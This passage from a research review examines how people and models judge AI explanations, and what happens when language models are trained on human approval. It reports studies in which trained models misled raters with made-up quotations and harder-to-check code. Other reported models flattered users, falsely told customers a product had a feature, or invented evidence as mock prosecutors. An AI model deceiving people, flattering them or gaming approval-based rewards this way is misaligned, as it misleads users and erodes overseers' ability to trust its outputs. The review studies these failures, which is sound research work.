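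The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. In other cases they supplied a detail that the paper calls "persuasive but not diagnostic". Because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one person predicted that the model would call police work dangerous. Such details led some people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

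Language models making the same kind of prediction appeared to gain far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These averages cover explanations by three models, whereas the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The predicting models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, a researcher who used these models in place of people would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

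Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found another problem with using models as predictors. They had language models predict the output of a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories (for example, short biographies by occupation). Half the test items were the classifier's mistakes, so a predictor that always gave the right category would score 50 percent. On several datasets, a model that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent. It must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes, which left little room for explanations to improve its predictions.

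Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0" didn't solve the problem. An "explanation" that gave only the name behind each label, and nothing about how the classifier worked, then beat every real explanation method.

### The best case for models' explanations

The strongest recent evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on structured cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each case they found a similar one in the same dataset, differing in at most two features, and five other models predicted the answer to it with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

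$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 percent.

To test whether this gain came from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The other four families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. A model's own explanation therefore carries some extra information, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. The predictors seem to have benefited mostly from a sensible account of how a capable model would decide such a case.

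Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. A rater would have seen no sign of this inconsistency in the first explanation, because the principle is respectable and fits the answer.

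The average also depends on what the model is explaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts instead of tables of patient data. Predictors did no better with the two models' ordinary explanations than with the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong. People most want an explanation when a model has done something strange, and a sensible account of how a capable model would decide is of little use in those cases.

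### When the answer is a whole text

Predicting a model's output is harder when it writes a paragraph instead of "yes" or "no", since nobody can guess its exact words. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke each explanation into points and measured how many of them appeared in the model's output for a new input. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a summary should include the key event, its summary of another article should include that article's key event.

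Three student raters checked the results for each task. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that rely on stored knowledge.

But the summaries had an easier test. The researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, and almost any competent summary of a news story includes the key event. A reader could have predicted that without an explanation, and the study has no condition that measures how often. In the medical task, the program that split explanations into points did so correctly only 57 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for news. Precision reached 1.00 when the model could see the explanation while writing its new output, and the researchers attribute the low medical scores to the model not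 following its own explanations. But an output written that way would tend to repeat wrongly extracted points too, so the check doesn't rule out splitting errors as a cause.

### Asking raters about faithfulness directly

Some studies ask raters how faithful an explanation is. Aziz (2026), in the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, did this for a program that detects hate speech. Eight raters saw 100 posts in four versions: with the program's label alone, with an explanation from a GPT model working independently, with one from a GPT model that knew the label, and with one from a GPT model that also knew how much each word had contributed to the label. The raters scored each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, for a total of 9,600 ratings.

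GPT's explanations scored higher than the bare label on all three scales. Raters' faithfulness scores had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. Information about the words' contributions raised the faithfulness scores by about 0.17 points but did not make raters better at telling which explanations were faithful.

The thesis's measure of faithfulness has a serious flaw. It relies on the words that people highlighted in a public dataset as making a post hateful to them. If the program had reacted to a different word, an explanation that correctly named that word would count as unfaithful. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that raters' scores didn't track other people's reasons for the label, but not whether they tracked the program's reasons.

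A second result, which doesn't depend on that measure, is that average trust was 96 to 98 percent as high when the label was wrong as when it was right. The sample is still a severe limit, because the 9,600 ratings reflect the habits of only eight people, and each had to give 1,200 scores, which would strain anyone's attention. The thesis justifies a larger study with a better measure of faithfulness, but it can't establish how people in general respond.

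### Should researchers aim for plausibility?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. Those who think they should argue that people need explanations they can follow, and that an accurate account of a model's internal calculations is useless to a patient or a loan officer. They add that people also judge one another's explanations by plausibility, and that a model that gives the reasons an expert would give may have learned to rely on the right information.

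*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts part of these arguments, agreeing that plausible explanations are easier to understand and make people readier to accept an answer. But an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a program identifies a bee in a photograph from the flower. That explanation would rank last for plausibility, but a reader who sees it in a caption understands at once what the program is doing and why it may fail on a bee without a flower.

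The argument about learning the right things conflates two ways of raising plausibility. Developers can train a model to use the features that experts use, which may improve both its answers and its explanations. Or they can leave the model unchanged and pick whichever explanation method people find most convincing, which corrects none of its answers and makes the wrong ones seem more justified.

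The critique also includes a theorem about people who decide with an AI system's help. If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, and plausibility determines which answers people accept, then the person and the system together cannot outperform whichever of them is better alone. Suppose the system is right 80 percent of the time and the person 70 percent. If the person accepts 90 percent of the system's answers, right or wrong, and works out the rest alone, they will be right 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79 percent of the time. If they instead accept 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, they will be right 86 percent of the time.

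The argument's weak point is its assumption that plausibility alone determines whether people accept an answer. A surgeon who recognises a type of tumour can reject a wrong answer however good its explanation looks. The paper does offer evidence that plausibility matters. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans with an AI system's help, and they tended to agree with the system when they found its explanation plausible. But they rated how closely the explanation matched their own clinical judgement, so doctors who already agreed with the system had a reason to rate its explanation highly.

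Explanations aren't always equally plausible for right and wrong answers. The paper cites earlier work on two medical imaging tasks that found no significant difference, but also a study of brain tumours in which plausibility correlated with the quality of the model's decisions at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. It proposes strengthening that link, so that explanations look good only when the answer is right.

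Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take a position between the two sides. Like the critics, they worry that convincing text can hide that an explanation is unfaithful and lead people to trust a model too much. But they think models' explanations can be valuable as arguments for a person to weigh, for example when a model sets out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the choice to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

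That last requirement seems too strong for their own example. A doctor can check whether a blood test supports a diagnosis without knowing what led the model to mention it, so the argument must be accurate but need not be faithful. An auditor looking for discrimination at the bank needs to know what led the model to refuse the loan, and a sound argument for refusing it would only obscure that. Plausibility alone is not enough for either use, and much of the dispute comes from treating the two as the same.

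An experiment could settle much of the remaining disagreement. Herrewijnen and colleagues call for tests of how explanations affect decisions, and the most informative test would show people the same mix of right and wrong answers with explanations of high plausibility, explanations of low plausibility, or no explanations. If the plausible explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, their defenders would have a strong case for using them to support decisions. If people just accepted more answers, both right and wrong, the critics would be right about misplaced trust. To serve an auditor's purposes, the test would also need to have participants predict the model's answers to new cases, including some where the stated reason and likely alternatives would lead to different answers.

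## What happens when a model is trained to earn high ratings?

Developers use human ratings to test language models and also to train them. If raters approve of convincing mistakes, training on their ratings can make a model's mistakes more convincing.

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two.
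2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
3. The first model writes new outputs and the reward model scores them. A training program then adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Developers use a reward model because the third step needs far more scores than people could give. The model in training therefore learns from a prediction of what raters would approve, rather than directly from what the developer wants, such as correct answers. If raters overlook errors in assertive text, the reward model may learn to score assertive text highly, without anyone intending it.

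A simpler method leaves the model unchanged, has it write several outputs, and keeps the one with the highest score. Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter, which picked one of five GPT-3 explanations, worked this way.

### Selecting on a mixed score

In this invented example, a model writes five explanations of a hard question. Each explanation's score is the sum of its accuracy and plausibility, both out of 10.

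| Explanation | Accuracy | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Explanation E wins, with plausibility 4 points above the average and accuracy slightly below the average of 5.4. The score weighted both qualities equally, but the five explanations were about equally accurate, so differences in plausibility decided the result.

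If plausibility and accuracy vary independently and follow bell curves, picking the explanation with the highest combined score raises each quality, on average, in proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation). With a standard deviation of 2 points for plausibility and 0.5 for accuracy, plausibility rises 16 times as much as accuracy.

The outcome therefore depends on the task as well as the raters. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by being more convincing. If it sometimes gets the answer right and always writes equally well, the same score selects almost entirely for accuracy.

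### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and co-authors traced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, partly to human ratings. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that optimising for predicted preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

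Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with a share $p$ of the time before training. In a simplified version of their result, every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer another. If agreeing scores higher by $\Delta$, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then

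$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Training amplifies whichever preference the reward model has learned. If the model agreed with the user 20 percent of the time before training and $\beta\Delta$ is 1, it will agree about 40 percent of the time afterward. If correcting the user scores higher by the same amount, agreement falls to about 8 percent.

The researchers tested how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers kept the best-scoring of several ordinary responses,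 sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

These reward models scored truthful answers higher on most of the questions, which is still a poor record for questions with known answers. Choosing answers by score made the answers to those questions more truthful.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, training on ratings from the users who asked the questions should produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from other people. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but didn't test it.

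### Hard questions and little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small and are now old.

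The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's ratings of similar answers and arguments. They trained another version with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbot responses. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs. Because people in a pilot study had mostly run two or three simple tests on each program, the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

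Human raters then checked outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

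| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' errors, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

To keep the comparison fair, the last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

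These figures also show where the extra approval went. A rater's error is either approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one, so

$$\text{approved and wrong} = \frac{\text{approved} + \text{errors} - \text{correct}}{2}$$

with each term a share of all outputs. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the share of outputs that were both wrong and approved rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model, 8 with the general one, and 14 for programs. The share that were correct and approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points. Practically all the additional approval went to wrong outputs.

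The raters' worse performance was not just due to less effort. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most individual raters also got worse, including 71 percent in one reading setting and 76 percent in the other.

Raters' comments suggest that the trained reading model had become better at inventing evidence, though both versions did it. On a question about open-access journals, both defended the wrong answer, but the trained version added made-up quotations full of economic statistics. One rater replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full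 set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed a rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than additional training itself, caused the problem.

### Faults in the training

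The paper's importance depends on whether it used a standard training procedure, as it says it did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they consider major bugs.

| Setting | What the model in training received | What produced its score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Only the beginning of each passage | A reward model that never saw the passage, either while learning or while scoring |
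| Reading, general | Only the beginning of each passage | A reward model that did not see the passage while scoring |
| Programs | Problem descriptions, about a third of them cut short | The two simplest tests |

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off after 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to settle the question. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so, as in the invented example, it could reward little except plausibility.

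In a rerun of the original code, the reading model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. It had evidently stopped working out the answer and was arguing for a fixed choice.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The code limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. But the score came from running real tests, so it partly reflected correctness, and the paper stated that it used only two tests.

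### The rerun and the reply

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, which was too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also revised the instructions and had the model reason before choosing. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50.

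They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But when their follow-up test cut the passages again and kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return, so the change of model or instructions must also have mattered. The absence of that pattern also doesn't prove that the model wasn't learning to persuade, because a score that rises while accuracy stays flat would be a warning sign too.

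The rerun shows that the model can learn to answer correctly when it has the passage. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still have become more convincing to people when it is wrong, but the rerun involved no human raters, so it couldn't test this.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they had limited the reward model on purpose. They argued that raters in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article, and that many developers also have to shorten long texts. The first argument has some merit. Before the model was trained, the study's raters were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even with the passage in front of them, and random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. A reward model that can't check answers at all is therefore not much worse than a person who has three minutes to check them.

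The defence works less well for the model in training. Cutting its passages removed most of its chances to raise its score by being right, and a developer who noticed this would normally fix it. The paper's main text didn't mention the cuts. An appendix table omits the passage from the inputs it lists, even for the model that saw part of it, so readers could hardly have learned of the problem there.

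The dispute does not affect the human measurements. Raters under time pressure approved 41 to 47 percent of the wrong reading answers before this training and 65 to 70 percent after it, so they did find the later arguments more convincing. It is unclear whether ordinary training on human approval would cause such an increase. The reading experiment is better evidence about training a model on questions that neither it nor its reward model can answer. The programming result is less doubtful, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the faults corrected.

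Chandna and colleagues, who criticise the paper, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products on the market. They add that those cases came from optimising for users' reactions, not for the ratings of people hired to check answers. They think the paper's numbers are probably much higher than the ordinary procedure would produce.

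### Models that had the facts

Two later studies avoid the main fault in the reading experiment, because the model in training had the information it needed to be honest.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8b as a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The customer could see only the price and asked about a particular feature. Another language model classified the assistant's statements. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

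| What the assistant had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 percent of responses earned the top satisfaction score, but the assistant made the false claim about two-thirds of the time when it had been told the opposite. The researchers estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it made false claims mostly because it had stopped reporting its beliefs accurately, not because those beliefs had become less accurate.

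Satisfaction was a very bad measure of honesty here because customers gave their ratings before they could discover that the product lacked the feature. Someone who rates an explanation without checking it similarly judges it before finding out whether it is true. A hired rater with the product's specifications could check the claim first.

Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, or using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than unsupported claims did. It is also hard to spot. When people tried to identify paltering and three related habits, their agreement was very low (alpha between 0.03 and 0.18), so the counts of these habits are much less certain than the figures in the table.

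Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed accuracy from the score almost completely. In simulations based on records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913, a small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model played the juror. The prosecutor's reward was how far it moved the juror towards conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

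When the juror started with a 10 percent belief in conviction, training raised the average shift in that belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors made these claims even though they had the evidence. They did not always identify them as false, and they became worse at doing so as training went on.

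The result shows what the pressure to persuade can do, but it is weak evidence of how human raters would respond, because the juror was a model. The same model also counted the inventions. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts in belief, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, though it didn't discourage it either.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the prosecutor to detect false claims did not reliably help on its own. The penalty was practical because every claim could be checked against a short list of evidence. People who rate explanations seldom have such a list.

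## How can a study separate persuasion from quality?

Researchers who write the explanations themselves know which claims are false, and they can change the wording while keeping the facts the same. They can then measure how much of a score comes from accuracy and how much from persuasive writing.

### Crossing accuracy with wording

Suppose researchers want to know whether persuasiveness or quality matters more to people who rate science explanations. They choose 40 questions with settled answers, such as why ice floats on water, and write two openings and two reasons for each question.

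| Part | Version | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Plain | "The answer has to do with what happens to water when it freezes." |
| Opening | Persuasive | "Physicists settled this question long ago, and the answer is beyond any doubt." |
| Reason | Accurate | "Water molecules settle further apart as they freeze, which makes ice less dense." |
| Reason | Inaccurate | "Water molecules become slightly lighter as they freeze, which makes ice less dense." |

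Pairing each opening with each reason gives four explanations per question. Every sentence in the example has 13 words, so length can't account for a difference in scores. Molecules don't get lighter when they freeze, but a reader who knows little physics could easily believe they do.

Two physicists check the reasons. A few people outside the study check that the persuasive openings sound more persuasive. Without that second check, if the study found no effect of wording, it would be unclear whether raters had resisted the persuasion or the openings weren't persuasive. Keeping the persuasion in its own sentence may make it easier for readers to ignore, as Weisberg and colleagues suspected of neuroscience language. The study may therefore underestimate the effect of persuasive wording that runs through a whole text.

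Each of 60 raters scores eight explanations, two of each kind, from 1 to 7. No rater sees the same question twice, because someone who read two versions of the ice explanation would soon guess what the study was about.

A study can randomize the order of explanations for each rater, since scores can drift during a session. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, moving an explanation from first to fourth place raised its rating by about 0.45 on the statistical model's scale. On the same scale, explanations that gave a real reason were rated about 0.7 higher than circular ones. Each person saw two explanations of each kind, so if the circular ones had always come last, the order effect would have hidden about two-fifths of that difference.

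Researchers can cross more than two features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers, crossed three subject areas with four disclaimer placements and the presence or absence of a persuasive cue. This gave 24 combinations, and each participant saw only about ten texts.

### Reading the four averages

Here are invented average ratings for the four kinds of explanation.

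| | Plain | Persuasive | Gain from persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Inaccurate | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Gain from accuracy | 1.2 | 0.5 | |

Accuracy raises ratings by 0.85 points on average (1.2 with plain wording, 0.5 with persuasive wording). Persuasive wording raises them by 0.95 points on average (0.6 for true explanations, 1.3 for false ones). These raters do notice accuracy, but persuasive wording shrinks the rating gap between true and false explanations by more than half.

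The persuasive inaccurate explanations score slightly higher than the plain accurate ones, so a study that compared only average ratings would favour a model that wrote persuasive falsehoods over one that wrote plain truths. A study that used only accurate explanations would have found the 0.6-point gain from persuasive wording but missed the larger gain for inaccurate explanations.

The larger gain for inaccurate texts may reflect the upper limit of the scale, because texts that already score well have less room to rise. On a five-point scale, the plain accurate explanations could have gained at most 1.0 point and the plain inaccurate ones at most 2.2. Persuasive wording would then have produced about 60 percent of the possible gain in both cases. The seven-point scale leaves more room at the top, so this is less of a concern.

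Researchers comparing two existing models can't choose how accurate the explanations are, but they can control the wording by rewriting both models' explanations in one plain style. Raters then score the originals and the rewrites. If a model leads only in the originals, its advantage probably comes from its wording. Somebody has to check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original.

### How many ratings the study needs

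Researchers first decide how small a difference they need to be able to detect. If $\delta$ is that difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the number of ratings in each of two groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 allows for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that exists. For a difference of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, the formula gives about 90 people per group. Researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the data, and correcting for this raises the number to about 92. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, give a similar figure, 99 people per group, for a slightly smaller difference of 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.3 standard deviations, the number rises to 175.

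With 92 ratings for each of the four kinds of explanation, the ice study could also detect the 0.7-point difference between the two gains from wording. If that difference were only 0.5 points, the study would need about 180 ratings for each kind, because the comparison involves four uncertain averages instead of two.

The persuasive inaccurate explanations led by 0.1 points. With 92 ratings of each kind, the 95 percent interval for that lead runs from about −0.25 to 0.45, and confirming the lead would take about 2,260 ratings of each kind. The researchers could conclude that persuasive wording had made up most of the 1.2 points lost to inaccuracy, but not that it had put the inaccurate explanations ahead.

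All these numbers assume that every rating is independent, with a new person and a new item each time. If each rater instead scored eight explanations of the same kind, and a fifth of the variation in scores came from how strict people are, the study would need 2.4 times as many ratings (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 221 per group instead of 92. The ice study avoids most of this increase by giving every rater all four kinds of explanation, so a strict rater lowers all four averages equally. But raters also differ in how much persuasive wording sways them, and the analysis has to allow for that.

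### A model with raters and items in it

A mixed model describes each score as a sum of effects the researchers want to measure and differences between particular raters and items. For the ice study, a simple version is

$$Y_{ri} = 2.8 + 1.2A + 1.3W - 0.7AW + u_r + v_i + (s_r + t_i)W + e_{ri}$$

$Y_{ri}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives item $i$. $A$ is 1 for an accurate explanation and 0 for an inaccurate one, and $W$ is 1 for persuasive wording and 0 for plain. The first four terms reproduce the table of averages. For an accurate, persuasive explanation, they add up to 2.8 + 1.2 + 1.3 − 0.7 = 4.6.

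The remaining terms allow for differences around those averages:

- $u_r$ is how generous the rater is
- $v_i$ is how well explanations of that item tend to score
- $s_r$ is how much more (or less) than usual persuasive wording sways that rater
- $t_i$ is how much more (or less) than usual it helps with that item
- $e_{ri}$ is whatever is left over

A full version would also have terms like $s_r$ and $t_i$ for accuracy. The model treats the rater and item terms as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates each curve's width. It can also handle incomplete data, which is useful because participants drop out. In Väth and colleagues' study, 44 of 430 rated fewer than four explanations.

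An analysis without these terms gives too many false alarms. Even with 60 raters, Steen and Markert found a false alarm rate of about 8 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Their simpler alternative is to assign raters and items to separate blocks in advance, average the scores within each block, and treat each block as one observation. This doesn't work if crowd workers can rate as many texts as they like.

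Ratings also need to be analyzed with a model that doesn't assume equal steps between the points of the scale. Väth and colleagues, like Steen and Markert, used an ordinal model, which estimates where on an underlying scale one score ends and the next begins. In Väth and colleagues' study, a rating of 0 covered a band 0.50 wide on that underlying scale, a rating of 1 covered 1.01, and a rating of 2 covered 1.23. A one-point difference therefore meant more at some places on the rating scale than at others.

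Models with many such terms can be hard to fit, and Väth and colleagues had to remove several. They then refitted the model many times, leaving out one participant or item each time, to check that no single one was responsible for the result.

### Why more raters can't replace more items

If persuasive wording helps some items much more than others, a study with few items may happen to include the unusual ones. With $R$ raters, $I$ items and $N$ ratings in a balanced design, the standard error of the average wording effect is about

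$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_r^2}{R} + \frac{\tau_i^2}{I} + \frac{4\sigma_e^2}{N}}$$

Here $\tau_r$ and $\tau_i$ are the standard deviations of the wording effect across raters and across items, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the leftover variation. The table assumes $\tau_r = \tau_i = 0.6$ and $\sigma_e = 1.0$. It gives the smallest wording effect that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting.

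| Items | 60 raters, 8 ratings each | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

With eight items, no number of raters would give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.5-point effect. The figures are slightly optimistic when there are few items, and the spreads are guesses that researchers would have to replace with values from a pilot study.

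Brysbaert and Stevens recommend using simulation to decide how many people and items a study needs. They drew small samples of both from a large existing dataset and counted how often the analysis found the known effect. For their data, a ready-made calculator had overestimated the chance of finding it. Their rule of 1,600 observations per condition is often useful, but it is for reaction times, where the effect in question was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so it doesn't apply to ratings.

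The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues for using new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original study had. If the ice study's result depended on a few odd questions, repeating it with the same questions would reproduce the mistake.

### Control texts

Researchers can also include explanations that nobody should rate highly. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two such controls in a study of 14 AI models that checked answers to questions about images. One was an empty text that would fit any question, with phrases such as "several key visual elements stand out that are directly relevant to the question". The other was a mismatched text, which gave the reasoning for a different question. When the question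 asked which country had the second-lowest GDP per person, for example, it discussed Tajikistan's share of disease.

Four people then rated a sample of the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were reading.

| Text | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanations | 4.75 | 4.54 |
| Mismatched text | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Empty text | 3.23 | 1.96 |

The raters found the mismatched texts fairly readable but still noticed that they gave no reason for the answer. A study that measured only readability would have missed most of the difference. The sample was small, with 11 or 12 texts of each kind, and agreement on coherence was only moderate (0.50 on a version of Gwet's coefficient). But a gap of 2.6 points on a five-point scale is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

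A high coherence score doesn't mean that an answer is right. Raters judged whether the text read as reasoning for the answer "regardless of whether that answer is correct", so a rater who followed the instructions would give full marks to a well-argued wrong answer. The correct answer to the GDP question was Ethiopia, whose line on the chart ended just above Pakistan's. A text that put Vietnam's line there would be just as coherent, and a reader would need the chart to see that it was false. The two reasons in the ice study are equally coherent, since lighter molecules would also make ice less dense.

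A study needs empty, mismatched and inaccurate explanations as controls, because each kind detects a different failure. Raters who score empty texts highly are probably responding to tone. Those who approve of mismatched texts may not be reading the question. Those who give high scores to coherent but inaccurate texts have missed the false claim. Researchers should leave the controls out when they calculate agreement between raters, because including them would inflate it.

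When raters also judge whether an answer is correct, some should see the answer without an explanation. In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, plain justifications lowered the models' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive arguments lowered it by 12.5. Comparing only those two would have suggested that the explanations had no effect. Empty texts made the models slightly more likely to reject answers, so the mere presence of an explanation didn't cause the drop. People may respond differently, and the human ratings didn't cover the plain justifications, but researchers can't assume that a plain explanation is neutral.

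### Which extra measures are worth the cost

Giving raters more time adds fairly few hours to a study. The ice study's 480 ratings would take four hours at 30 seconds each, the time Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters took to compare two explanations, and 16 hours at two minutes each, the time Huang and colleagues' trained students took. But the evidence that more time alone helps is weak. Wen and colleagues' raters used the full three minutes they had for the reading questions and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

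Access to evidence has better support. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks, the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons. In the experiment by Kim and others, people also relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources. But the evidence has to be short enough to use, and researchers should choose it without regard to the answer. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, a red box around the object that the answer named lowered correct rejections from 57.5 to 50.3 percent. The box drew attention to that object even when the answer was wrong.

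Expert raters cost more, and though they may be less swayed by decorative detail from their own field, they may be no better at spotting an empty explanation. Unless the explanations are meant for experts, it is a better use of experts' time to have a few of them establish which explanations are accurate than to have them score every text.

Checking claims one by one is slow but the most direct way to measure accuracy. The checkers should see each claim separately from the surrounding text, so that a confident tone is less likely to influence them. This method depends on splitting the text correctly, which the program in Limpijankit and colleagues' study often failed to do with medical suggestions. An explanation can also mislead with true statements alone, so someone has to judge whether the claims support the conclusion and whether the text left out anything important.

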